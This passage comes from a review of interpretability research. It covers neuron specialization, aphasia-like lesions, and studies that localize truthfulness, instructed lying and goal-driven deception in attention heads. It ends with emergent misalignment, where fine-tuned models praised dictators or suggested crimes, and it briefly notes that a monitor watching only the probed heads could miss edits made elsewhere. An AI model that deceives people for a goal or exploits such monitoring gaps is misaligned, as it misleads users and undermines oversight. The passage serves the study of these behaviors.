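Tasks also share more neurons within a domain than across domains. The overlap between two tasks' neurons, measured as the shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either set, averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 and 120 shared neurons. So even two tasks in the same domain typically have mostly different top neurons.

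Tasks in a domain also share a topic. Social problems mention people and feelings, while physical ones mention objects and materials, so the neurons might respond to subject matter rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which can represent the meanings of such words but can't solve most of the problems. It answered both versions correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, where chance is 25%. The language tasks still separated from the reasoning tasks, but the three kinds of reasoning did not clearly separate from one another.

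This comparison shows that the tasks and the method don't produce four domains in every model. It is weaker evidence against the subject-matter explanation, because GPT-2 usually scored the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching ranks neurons by their effect on the difference between the two answers, so if the model's output barely changes between versions, the ranking may be mostly noise, whatever the neurons respond to.

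In a second, more direct test of wording, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures that range from shared vocabulary to sentence meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, the prompt-based groupings scored between 0.04 and 0.39, and the grouping based on neurons scored 0.78. Belonging to the same domain also predicted shared neurons after they statistically controlled for each measure, although the effect was smallest when they controlled for the measure based on whole sentences. Like the GPT-2 comparison, this control concerns which neurons the tasks share, not the losses of accuracy.

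It also compares only the prompts, not the answers. Han and colleagues measured neurons at the last position before the answer, where some may help produce a particular kind of answer. For example, all nine arithmetic tasks have numerical answers. Seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones also share a template with two solved examples, which might partly explain why physical tasks shared more neurons with other domains than any other group. It would be useful to test whether the neurons for physical and social questions still differ from those for arithmetic when those questions also have numerical answers.

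Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. The grouping by neurons recovered most of the four domains, which supports the boundaries between them. But they had told the algorithm to form four groups, so the result doesn't show that four is the right number.

The domains also look less separate when more neurons are included. In Qwen2.5-32B, going from the top 0.1% of neurons to the top 5% raised the loss within domains from 18.3 to 43.0 points, but the loss across domains rose proportionally much more, from about 2 to 17. The strongest neurons are fairly specific to a domain, while many weaker ones affect several. The study also leaves out attention heads, which could connect the domains or be specialized themselves.

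### Spread over every neuron and still separable

Two functions can be separable even if a search finds no separate neurons for them. Suppose a network represents two quantities, A and B, with two neurons. The first neuron's value is A + B and the second's is A − B. If A is 3 and B is 1, the neurons have the values 4 and 2. Later parts of the network recover A as half the sum of the two values and B as half the difference.

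| Intervention | Neuron values | A as recovered | B as recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Silence the first neuron | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Silence the second neuron | 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the direction (1, −1) | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Silencing either neuron corrupts both A and B, but removing a direction deletes one and leaves the other intact. A researcher who lesioned only neurons would find no dissociation, although the network has completely separate representations of A and B.

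In this example, rotating the coordinate axes is enough to separate the quantities because their two directions are at right angles. In other cases they are not. If the first neuron's value is A + B and the second's is B, the direction to remove is (1, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B. No rotation can line up both directions with the axes, but a general linear map can, because it may also stretch and skew the space.

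Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned these three possibilities into a test. They look for a matrix Q that converts a network's activations h into new coordinates:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first block should contain what function A needs, the second what function B needs, and the third everything else. In the strictest version of the test, Q may only regroup the neurons. In the next, it may rotate the space, and in the loosest, it may be any invertible matrix that keeps distortion of the space within a limit. To test the result, the researchers set one block to zero, convert back to the original coordinates and let the network continue.

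They score the outcome with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones. Negative values are set to zero. If removing z_A lowers accuracy by 60 points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing z_B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 5 on task A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

Saha and colleagues applied the test to small recurrent networks, whose 256 units update step by step as input arrives. Each network had learned 11 tasks. They mainly compared two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Earlier work had found specialized units in networks with the softplus activation function but not in networks with tanh.

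| What the researchers removed | Index with softplus | Index with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better grouping of neurons in the tanh network raised the index only to 0.08. So the network separates the two tasks considerably, but not by neuron.

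A flexible enough search might separate anything, so Saha and colleagues tested this on ten other networks, which had to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus. General linear maps gave an average index of 0.261 in these networks, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In the networks with 11 tasks, the index never exceeded 0.052 for pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, even at the most favorable settings. These controls are better than most in this literature because they repeat the search in cases where it ought to fail.

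The motion and color networks also show why decoding isn't enough. One direction predicted the strength of the motion quite well and another predicted the color, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks' decisions depended on subspaces of around 15 dimensions.

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q to separate an image's content from its artistic style, or a sentence's meaning from its grammatical structure. They tested each subspace by retrieval, without removing anything, checking whether the nearest neighbors of an image or sentence share the intended property. In one small language model, the syntax subspace retrieved sentences with the same structure far better than the meaning subspace did. Its relative advantage was 0.94, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.33 when Q could only regroup neurons. For meaning,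 the figures were 0.66 and 0.16.

This is evidence that information about syntax and meaning is separable in the model's activations, but retrieval can't show that the model uses the two separately. Saha and colleagues suggest behavioral tests as the next step.

Saha and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, who did find that neurons specialize. Han and colleagues compared language with reasoning and put grammar and word meaning in the same domain, whereas Saha and colleagues tried to separate structure from meaning within language. The two groups also examined different parts of the model, and neurons inside the MLP blocks may specialize even if the coordinates of a layer's output don't.

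### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often drop small words and endings. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little meaning. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model talk like one kind of patient or the other.

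The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, because a large archive contains patients' answers to the same requests. They trained a classifier to assign an answer to one of five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, a class for two milder types of aphasia, and "model scrambles", meaning garbled text that no patient would produce. The search for a lesion then has three steps:

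1. Zero each head separately and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier detects the target type of aphasia in the resulting answer.
2. Zero the heads together in that order, adding one at a time, until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Restore every head that isn't needed to keep the probability above 0.5.

The search targeted aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. The researchers compared search methods on seven of the 11 models, which gave 42 combinations of model, request and target. The search succeeded in 38 of these, and in 54 of the 66 combinations across all 11 models. Methods guided by similarity to patients' transcripts, without the classifier, succeeded in at most 10 of the 42. In one example, Llama-2-13B with 101 heads removed began its story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Human experts agreed with the classifier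 on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

These numbers are evidence that the search is good at producing the target symptom, but not that the removed heads are responsible for grammar or meaning. In the 13 cases where the researchers had both a Broca and a Wernicke lesion for the same model and request, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the smaller one's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer more like Wernicke's too (median rank correlation 0.93).

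The lesions also failed to produce their type of aphasia on other requests. Of 184 answers that the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions gave to new prompts, the classifier assigned only one to the intended type. The lesioned models still did worse on 15 short questions that test comprehension and repetition, typically getting four right, compared with 8.5 when intact. A patient with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic, but these lesions seem to impair language in general and to produce the specific type only in the one answer on which the search optimized them.

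Steering reproduced the type of aphasia better. The researchers subtracted the average activation on healthy transcripts from the average on patients' transcripts and added the difference to an intact model's activations. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognized Broca's aphasia in 44 of 76 answers steered toward it, and Wernicke's in nine. Of the 77 answers steered toward Wernicke's, at least one expert recognized Wernicke's in 44 and Broca's in 13. The two steering directions are nearly parallel, with typical cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90, so a small difference between them must determine the type. As with refusal, these results show that the directions can control the behavior, but not whether the model normally uses them.

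Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* that lesions aimed at model parts linked to Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia caused more systematic, aphasia-like damage than random lesions of the same size. They selected the parts by training models on patients' speech and multiplying each weight by its gradient. This product measures how much the weight matters to that training.

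A random lesion of equal size is a weak comparison, because parts selected this way may matter for all kinds of language. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a similar score to find weights that matter across several languages. Zeroing 1% of them in Qwen2.5-7B raised its perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so it could no longer predict text. A better control for an aphasia lesion would remove parts that matter just as much for ordinary text but have no particular link to the target type.

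### Random directions undo the lesions too

If a lesion makes a model produce text like a Broca patient's by pushing its activations along the Broca direction, removing that direction should reverse the effect. The October study tested this on all 54 successful lesions by removing, after every layer, the direction that matched the lesion's target. Of the 54 resulting answers, 53 no longer counted as the target type, and the other was too short to score.

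Removing the matching direction undid the lesion 98% of the time, but removing a random direction did so 93% of the time. The researchers tested three random directions, one at a time, and these undid 51, 50 and 50 of the lesions. Nearly all of the apparent success therefore comes from disturbing the model at all, so it can't support the claim that each lesion works through its own direction.

The search method helps explain why almost any disturbance is enough to move an answer out of the target class. The search adds heads to the lesion until the target's probability passes 0.5, then prunes the lesion until restoring any single head would bring the probability back to 0.5 or below, so the resulting state is fragile. An answer can also leave the target class in many ways, only one of which is a return to healthy speech.

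After removal of the matching direction, the classifier labeled 52 of the 53 answers as scrambled and none as healthy. The classifier somewhat overuses the scrambled label, which it also gave to 13 of the 54 answers from intact models. But a separate check for loops and non-words found that 35 of the 53 answers were broken, and none of the intact models' answers were. Removing random directions did less harm. Of the 151 successful removals, 111 left fluent text, and the classifier labeled 34 of those texts as healthy speech.

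Removing a direction deletes the part of the activation that lies along it, and that part may be larger for a meaningful direction than for a random one. To control for this, the researchers also pushed the activations backward along each direction by a fixed amount. This undid the lesion in 95% of attempts with the matching direction and 91% with random ones. Only 9.7% of pushes with the matching direction led to fluent, healthy speech, compared with 5.2% for random directions. The matching direction may therefore have a small specific effect, but counting undone lesions almost completely hides it.

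This control weakens the claim about reversal more than the claim about steering. Experts judged that adding each of the two directions to intact models produced a different type of aphasia, and a general disturbance would not explain that difference.

### Do damaged models resemble patients?

Researchers disagree about whether the effects of this damage resemble human aphasia. According to the October study, Roll and colleagues (2026) gave damaged language models a text-based aphasia test and concluded that the models' errors do not genuinely resemble those of patients. They argue that models and brains are organized in fundamentally different ways.

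In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) argue that disturbed models resemble stroke patients in the errors they make. They used pat
ients' data to build a method that predicts the location of a person's brain damage from the kinds of errors the person makes. Then they disturbed the layers of a model that can process images, had it name pictures, and applied the same method to its errors. In 67% of the conditions, the predicted damage matched the real damage of patients with similar errors better than expected by chance.

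This result is weak evidence about how functions are divided among the model's own parts. The predictor was trained on patients, so if it works, it should assign any human-like mixture of errors to the area that is damaged in patients with that mixture. A made-up list of errors might pass the same test. The result does suggest that the model's mixtures of errors often fall within the human range.

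Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, used a harder test by checking whether patients and the model have trouble with the same pictures. They compared 88 patients with a disturbed 13-billion-parameter model on 175 pictures and sorted the responses into eight categories. They predicted no match for errors that depend on the sounds of words, because the model works with fragments of text and has no stage that assembles sounds. In six categories, including errors of meaning such as "dog" for "cat", the correlations between patients and the model across pictures were between 0.32 and 0.50. In the other two, similar-sounding words (such as "mat" for "cat") and invented words unrelated to the target, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08, neither distinguishable from zero.

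The prediction could have failed, so its success is better evidence for a partial resemblance than a match in overall proportions of errors. But the correlations account for only 10% to 25% of the variation between pictures, and some of that may just reflect how hard each picture is to name. Familiar objects with distinctive shapes are probably easier for both patients and models, even if the two name them in quite different ways.

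## Honesty and truthfulness: attention heads, directions and random controls

Random directions undid the aphasia lesions almost as often as the matching direction did. Similarly, in research on honesty, editing randomly chosen attention heads made a model as truthful as editing the heads where truthfulness is supposedly located. Which localization claim this refutes depends on what "honesty" means, and researchers have used the word for at least three behaviors.

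*Truthfulness*, as most of these studies measure it, means giving true answers to questions that tend to elicit false ones. The usual test is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about popular misconceptions. A model can fail it just by repeating an error it learned in training. *Instructed lying* means obeying a prompt that asks for false answers. To do this reliably, a model has to work out the true answer and avoid it, but it is also following an instruction. *Goal-driven deception* means misleading someone to achieve a goal without being asked to lie, such as hiding a car's defects to sell it. A part of the network could matter for one of these behaviors and not for the others.

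### Truthfulness in 48 heads

The claim that truthfulness depends on a few attention heads goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). In LLaMA-7B, the accuracy of probes at telling true answers from false ones was about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers. Li and colleagues wanted to close this gap by steering the model.

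LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. For each of these 1,024 heads, they trained a probe to predict from the head's output whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question was true. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best, on a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and added a vector to the output o of each one while the model wrote its answers:

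o_new = o + ασθ

Here θ is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and α is the strength of the intervention. The best results came with α at 15 or 20, so the intervention shifted each head's output by 15 or 20 standard deviations.

A model could get a perfect score for truth by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so the main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The table compares interventions in LLaMA-7B, with the strength of each tuned separately.

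| Intervention | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random directions | 31.2% |
| Directions from the probes | 34.8% |
| Differences between averages | 42.3% |
| All heads, without selection | 35.4% |

The direction matters, and selecting heads works better than steering all of them. But a claim about location requires steering 48 random heads along their own average differences, and none of these comparisons does that. One probe that read all the heads together was right 84.4% of the time, barely more often than the best single head. This also leaves the location open, because the best head may hold nearly all the information about truth, or many heads may hold copies of it.

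Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seems to play an outsized role, but they did not claim to understand what the steering does inside the model.

### Instructed lying in 46 heads

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, made a similar claim about instructed lying. They prompted LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether simple statements were true or false. On scientific facts, its accuracy was 96.2% under the honest prompt and 4.4% under the lying prompt. Since guessing would give about 50%, the model must have used information about which statements were true when it lied.

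They then copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%, more than patching any other five layers did. To find which heads mattered, they repeated this patch 320 times, leaving out a different one of the layers' 320 heads each time. Accuracy fell in 46 cases. Patching only these 46 heads, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, raised accuracy to 83%, so patching some of the other heads had apparently lowered it.

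Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using one lying prompt and 50 statements, then tested them on other prompts and topics. The table gives the model's accuracy on scientific facts, including when they copied the same heads in the opposite direction.

| Lying prompt | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with honest heads | Honest run with lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be a deceitful AI (used to choose the heads) | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
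| Answer in a lying manner | 99.4% | 2.5% | 98.1% | 32.7% |
| Manipulate your user | 96.2% | 2.5% | 78.0% | 18.2% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 96.2% | 8.2% | 88.7% | 71.1% |

If lying is the behavior to explain, the third column of numbers tests necessity and the fourth tests sufficiency. In the last row, honest signals in the 46 heads stopped most of the lying, but lying signals in the same heads made an honest model lie only some of the time. On statements about companies, lying signals from the same prompt lowered the honest model's accuracy only from 98.4% to 95.3%. These heads therefore seem to carry something that is necessary for lying but not always sufficient to produce it.

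The evidence for the range of layers is fairly good. Every group of five layers received the same treatment, and two other methods identified the same region. Many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs up to about layer 23. After that, some gave the wrong answer as much as 90% of the time, as if the model had reversed its representation of truth. Erasing linearly readable information about truth did the most damage in layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29.

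The evidence for the 46 heads is weaker, because Campbell and colleagues did not compare them with 46 random heads from the same layers. With 50 statements, one changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points, so some heads may have been selected by chance. Campbell and colleagues also note that the reversal could concern truth, the intention to lie, or just the words "True" and "False", so it is unclear what information the heads carry.

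### The same edit at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch added the missing control for truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which also has 1,024 heads, and began much as Li and colleagues had:

1. They trained a probe on each head and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
2. They computed a steering vector for each of these heads from its average outputs on true and false answers, and tried a range of strengths.
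3. They did the same for 16 randomly chosen heads, and repeated this with 16 different random sets.

The probed heads won easily (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering at random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness at all.

Wang and Veitch suspected that this apparently strong evidence for the location came from an unfair comparison. The same activations determine both which heads the probes select and what the steering vectors are. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, its probe will do badly, and the average difference used as its steering vector will be mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have done worse because their vectors were poor, not because the heads were in the wrong place. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location.

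They searched for that edit by fine-tuning. The training data pair each question with a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻. If π₀ is the probability that the original model assigns to an answer and π is the edited model's, training pushes the quantity

log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))

toward a fixed positive target. The true answer has to gain on the false one, but only by a set amount, which discourages the edit from distorting the model more than necessary.

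They also had to confine the edit to chosen heads. In each layer, the model joins the outputs of the 32 heads into one long vector o and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the attention block's output. A rank-one edit adds the product of one column and one row to this matrix. Wang and Veitch wrote the column as Wb and the row as aᵀ, which gives

new output = Wo + (a·o)Wb = Wo + (a·o) Σ W_h b_h

The sum runs over the heads, and W_h is the part of W that handles head h. The vector b_h acts as a steering vector for that head, and the number a·o sets its strength for each input. If b_h is fixed at zero for all heads except the chosen ones, the edit writes only through the chosen heads.

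When the optimized edit could change all heads, it gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than steering. It did about as well when confined to the 16 probed heads. But it often did just as well when confined to 16 random heads, using the same random sets on which steering had failed.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to make a model do almost anything, so Wang and Veitch also optimized a separate edit at each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these edits matched the edit that used all the heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 are typical, around 200 of the model's heads would work equally well, though the small sample makes that number very uncertain. The other 19 edits fell short, so location does seem to matter somewhat, but not in the way the probes suggested.

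The benchmark changes only the attention output matrices, with one rank-one update in each layer, so it is weaker than the phrase "finetuning the entire model" suggests. The edits are also less local than they sound. The restriction applies to b but not to a, so an edit at one head can still depend on the output of every head in its layer. Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs 2 and 1, and W adds them. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.5), the edit is made at the second head, but the amount it adds to the layer's output, 2 × 0.5 = 1, depends on the first head's output and not on the second's.

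An edit at a random head might therefore use information about truth from a probed head in the same layer. Wang and Veitch mention that one could use a constant strength instead, which would make the test cleaner. The result would still count against the original inference, because a random head would be a good enough place to make the edit.

### What the random heads leave open

The experiment shows that a successful edit does not establish where a behavior is located, because the edit may work equally well at random heads. Hase and colleagues similarly found that tracing a fact does not predict where an edit will work. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports a comparable result for models that process both images and text. Its selected sets of 100 heads placed three to six times as much attention on the image as random sets from the same layers, but steering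 the selected heads had effects within the range found for random sets.

Wang and Veitch also write that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable", which goes further than their experiments show. They never removed the probed heads, so they did not test whether the unedited model relies on them. Alpaca might normally use the 16 probed heads to give true answers, even though training can produce the same answers through many others. Similarly, the three-unit network normally uses *a*, although driving *c* works just as well.

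The obvious test is to ablate the 16 probed heads on questions that the model answers truthfully, and compare the drop in truthful answers with the drop from ablating random heads that matter equally for ordinary text. A larger drop for the probed heads would show that the model uses them. No drop would be harder to interpret, because self-repair by other parts of the model could hide their role.

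The simple steering result may be weak evidence that the model uses the probed heads. At each head, the steering vector is a difference that the head already produces between true and false answers, whereas the optimized edit is not limited to that difference. Amplifying the existing difference helped at the probed heads but rarely at random ones, which suggests that later layers respond to it in the right way. But noisy vectors at the random heads would also explain this result, and strengths like those Li and colleagues used are far outside the normal range. Patching the heads' outputs between true and false answers would avoid such extreme values.

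The probed heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, even with optimized edits. These questions test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true answer than to false ones, all fixed in advance. The model might never write any of these answers itself, so its score can improve while the answers it writes stay the same. Wang and Veitch suggest that the heads may play a special role in what the model "knows" rather than in what it writes, but they don't consider this result rigorous evidence.

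As with refusal, a monitor that covers only the probed heads could miss changes made elsewhere, and the five single heads show that such changes are possible.

### Removing the heads that matter for lying

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, removed attention heads to study instructed lying rather than truthfulness. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions with and without an instruction to lie. They kept the questions the model nearly always answered correctly without the instruction and nearly always answered incorrectly with it.

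They zeroed each of the 1,024 heads in turn and selected the one whose removal reduced lying the most. With that head still zeroed, they searched for the best second head, and so on. With 12 heads zeroed, the model gave false answers about as often as it did without an instruction to lie.

Each step of this search starts with the previously chosen heads already removed, so the search can find backup heads that would be missed by ranking heads on the effect of removing each one alone. But choosing 12 heads this way takes more than 12,000 trials, and the search always keeps the best result. A fair random-location control would run the same search on a random half of the heads, or on all the heads except the first 12. If that search found another 12 heads whose removal stopped the lying, the first 12 would not be unique.

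It is also unclear whether these heads are specific to lying or help the model follow instructions in general, since a model that ignores an instruction to lie will tell the truth. Huan and colleagues traced part of the lying process to the fixed tokens that separate the user's question from the model's answer. At these tokens, the model attends to the subject of the question around layer 10 and to words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. Around layer 13, it passes the result to the last token before the answer. Disabling the MLP blocks at the separating tokens in the early and middle layers stopped the lying but hardly affected true answers.

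Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses these tokens specifically for lying. However, the model tells the truth by default, so it doesn't have to carry any unusual instruction to the answer when it does so. An instruction such as answering in French would be a better comparison. If the same interventions made the model answer in English, the tokens would be carrying other instructions as well as the instruction to lie.

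They also steered the model along a direction computed from 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth. Applying this direction in layers 10 to 15 raised the rate of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt asked for lies. The opposite direction lowered the rate to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 61.3% to 59.7%. This is some evidence that the steering is selective, but not that removing the 12 heads is.

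In a test of goal-driven deception, the model played a salesperson talking to a buyer for three rounds. Steering toward honesty generally made the model more honest and less successful at selling, but at a given level of honesty, it sold more than a model controlled with prompts alone. A direction derived from instructed lies can therefore influence goal-driven deception too. It is less certain that the direction acts on deception in particular, because one that only made the salesperson blunter might have the same effect.

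### The sentence at which a model commits to deceiving

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied goal-driven deception in four models that write out their reasoning. They built five situations where a model could gain by deceiving: a bluffing card game, guiding an explorer through a maze for a fee per instruction, recommending investments on commission, selling a used car, and negotiating a job offer. They never instructed the models to deceive, and they used fixed rules to determine whether a model had.

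They first located where deception arises in a model's reasoning. At selected points, they kept the text so far, generated 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in deception. If the share rises from 0.2 before a sentence to 0.7 after it, the sentence raises the probability of deception by 0.5. They counted any increase above 0.3 as a commitment to deceive.

| Model | Deceptive cases with such a jump | Heads selected | Share of all heads |
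|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 32 | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 64 | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 128 | 8.3% |

In three of the four models, most deceptive cases had no detectable jump. The probability may have risen gradually or been high from the start. The results for attention heads therefore apply only to the cases with a detectable jump.

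To find the heads, Merrill and Srivastava paired each deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model had generated from the same preceding text. They copied head outputs from the honest sentence into the deceptive one and measured how much the deceptive sentence's average per-token probability fell. They used only the card game to select the smallest group of top-ranked heads that at least halved this probability, then tested the same heads on the other four situations.

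In these new situations, patching the selected heads reduced the probability by 30.7% to 77.3%, depending on the model. Patching random heads, including sets matched by layer, typically reduced it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. In every model, copying outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences also had a smaller effect than copying them from honest ones.

This is the best evidence for particular heads in these honesty studies. Patching copies outputs the model itself produced, so the effect can't come from an optimized vector that would work almost anywhere in the model. The heads also had to work in four situations that weren't used to choose them.

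However, the measure is the probability of one particular deceptive sentence, and the model might deceive just as often with different wording. Copying activations from the honest sentence could also make the original wording less likely simply because the honest sentence uses different words. The unrelated deceptive sentences only partly control for this, because they come from different contexts. A second deceptive sentence generated from the same preceding text would be a closer match.

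Merrill and Srivastava measured behavior directly in a small steering experiment on R1-Distill Qwen-7B. In each situation, they took ten points where the model was likely to deceive and steered the selected heads toward honesty for the next 50 tokens. The rate of deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They regard this drop as a lower bound on the effect, because the model can return to deceiving once the steering stops. The definition of deception is also loose in the maze situation, where any advice that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, including an honest mistake.

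### Directions that detect lies but do not produce them

A direction can detect lies very well but fail to cause them. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested this mainly with instructed lies. Some prompts asked the model to treat a falsehood as true in a story, and others asked it to win a game by making the user believe something false, which also gave it a goal. A probe trained on one small model and applied to another separated lies from honest answers with an average AUC of 0.933, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer.

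Nyoma then computed the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and added this direction while the model answered questions about eight facts it knew. The correct word disappeared from all eight answers, but the model wasn't lying. It wrote "Harmony" in the example about Mercury and "Snowfall" in the one about Everest. When Nyoma counted only plausible false answers as successes, the success rate was zero out of eight at every layer and strength. Subtracting the direction when the model was lying restored the correct answer in none of eight cases.

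One possible reason is that a plausible lie requires a specific false answer, which differs from question to question. A single fixed vector can't supply all these answers, so it can only work by triggering a process that generates them. A direction that distinguishes lying from honest runs may instead be a by-product of that process, or of the prompt.

Nyoma describes the direction as readable but not writable, though the detection and steering tests didn't use quite the same direction. The detector compares each activation with those from 48 reference prompts so that it can work across models with different internal coordinates, while the steering used the raw difference between averages. The detection result also depends partly on the prompts. When Nyoma padded honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, detection still worked between Qwen and a second model, SmolLM2, but not for pairs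 that included a third, Phi-3. In one such pair, the AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, though this may be because padding disturbs Phi-3.

Steering worked better in other models. In the same paper, Nyoma trained a GPT-2 model to lie in response to a trigger, and steering raised its correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20, on average. The direction that Huan and colleagues used in a larger model had a much bigger effect. The failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore shows that detection does not guarantee control, but it does not rule out steering with directions for lying.

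*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) also reports that steering failed, in this case along directions associated with correct reasoning, which is different from all three kinds of honesty. The researchers chose their settings on validation data, then compared results on the same 256 test problems with and without steering. They found no consistent benefit from steering selected or random heads. In one configuration that steered all 22 available heads, three outcomes improved and seven got worse, a difference that chance could easily produce.

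### Sites that fail on new cases

The heads that Merrill and Srivastava chose in the card game still worked in new situations, but the sites found in a search for where misleading cues affect a model's answers did not. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that an expert endorsed a wrong option. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the endorsed option with it. This behavior is closest to truthfulness, because the cue can lead the model to a false answer but nobody asks it to lie.

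They copied activations from the run without the cue into the run with it and measured R, the share of the lost margin that each patch restored, a ratio like the one in causal tracing. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the endorsed one. They clipped R to between 0 and 1. In seven tests, they compared the average R in cases where the cue had changed the answer with the average in matched cases where it had not. The average was higher in the changed cases in only one test, a scan of six layers and 24 token positions. It was lower in the changed cases when they patched the most promising sites from the scan together, and also when they chose sites on some of the cases and tested them on the rest.

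This scan tests 144 sites, across six layers and 24 positions. Even if none of them had any effect, the largest of 144 independent measurements would average about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Neighboring sites are not independent, so the true figure is lower. The largest measured effect will still tend to exceed that site's real effect, so estimating the real effect requires testing the site on new cases.

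The negative results are hard to interpret too, because R depends on how much margin there was to restore. Suppose the cue lowers the margin from 4 to −2 in a changed case, and a patch raises it by 1.5, giving an R of 1.5/6, or 0.25. In an unchanged case, the cue might lower the margin only from 4 to 3.5, so a patch that raises it by 0.5 has an R of 1. The patch had three times as large an effect in the changed case, yet R is lower there, so the comparison is negative. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore conclude only that their methods did not find a compact site, not that none exists. Comparing the raw changes in the margin as well would show whether the negative differences come from the patches or from dividing by the lost margin.

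## Emergent misalignment: directions found after fine-tuning

Researchers studying emergent misalignment create the behavior themselves, whereas the studies of refusal and honesty looked for the source of behaviors that models already had. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards, it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. When the training requests were for insecure code to use in a security course, most of this misbehavior disappeared, so the code alone did not explain it.

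In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in every field also produced broad misalignment, but the matching correct advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

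Because fine-tuning creates the behavior, researchers can compare the same model before and after, and they can restrict what training may change.

### A small adapter and a shared direction

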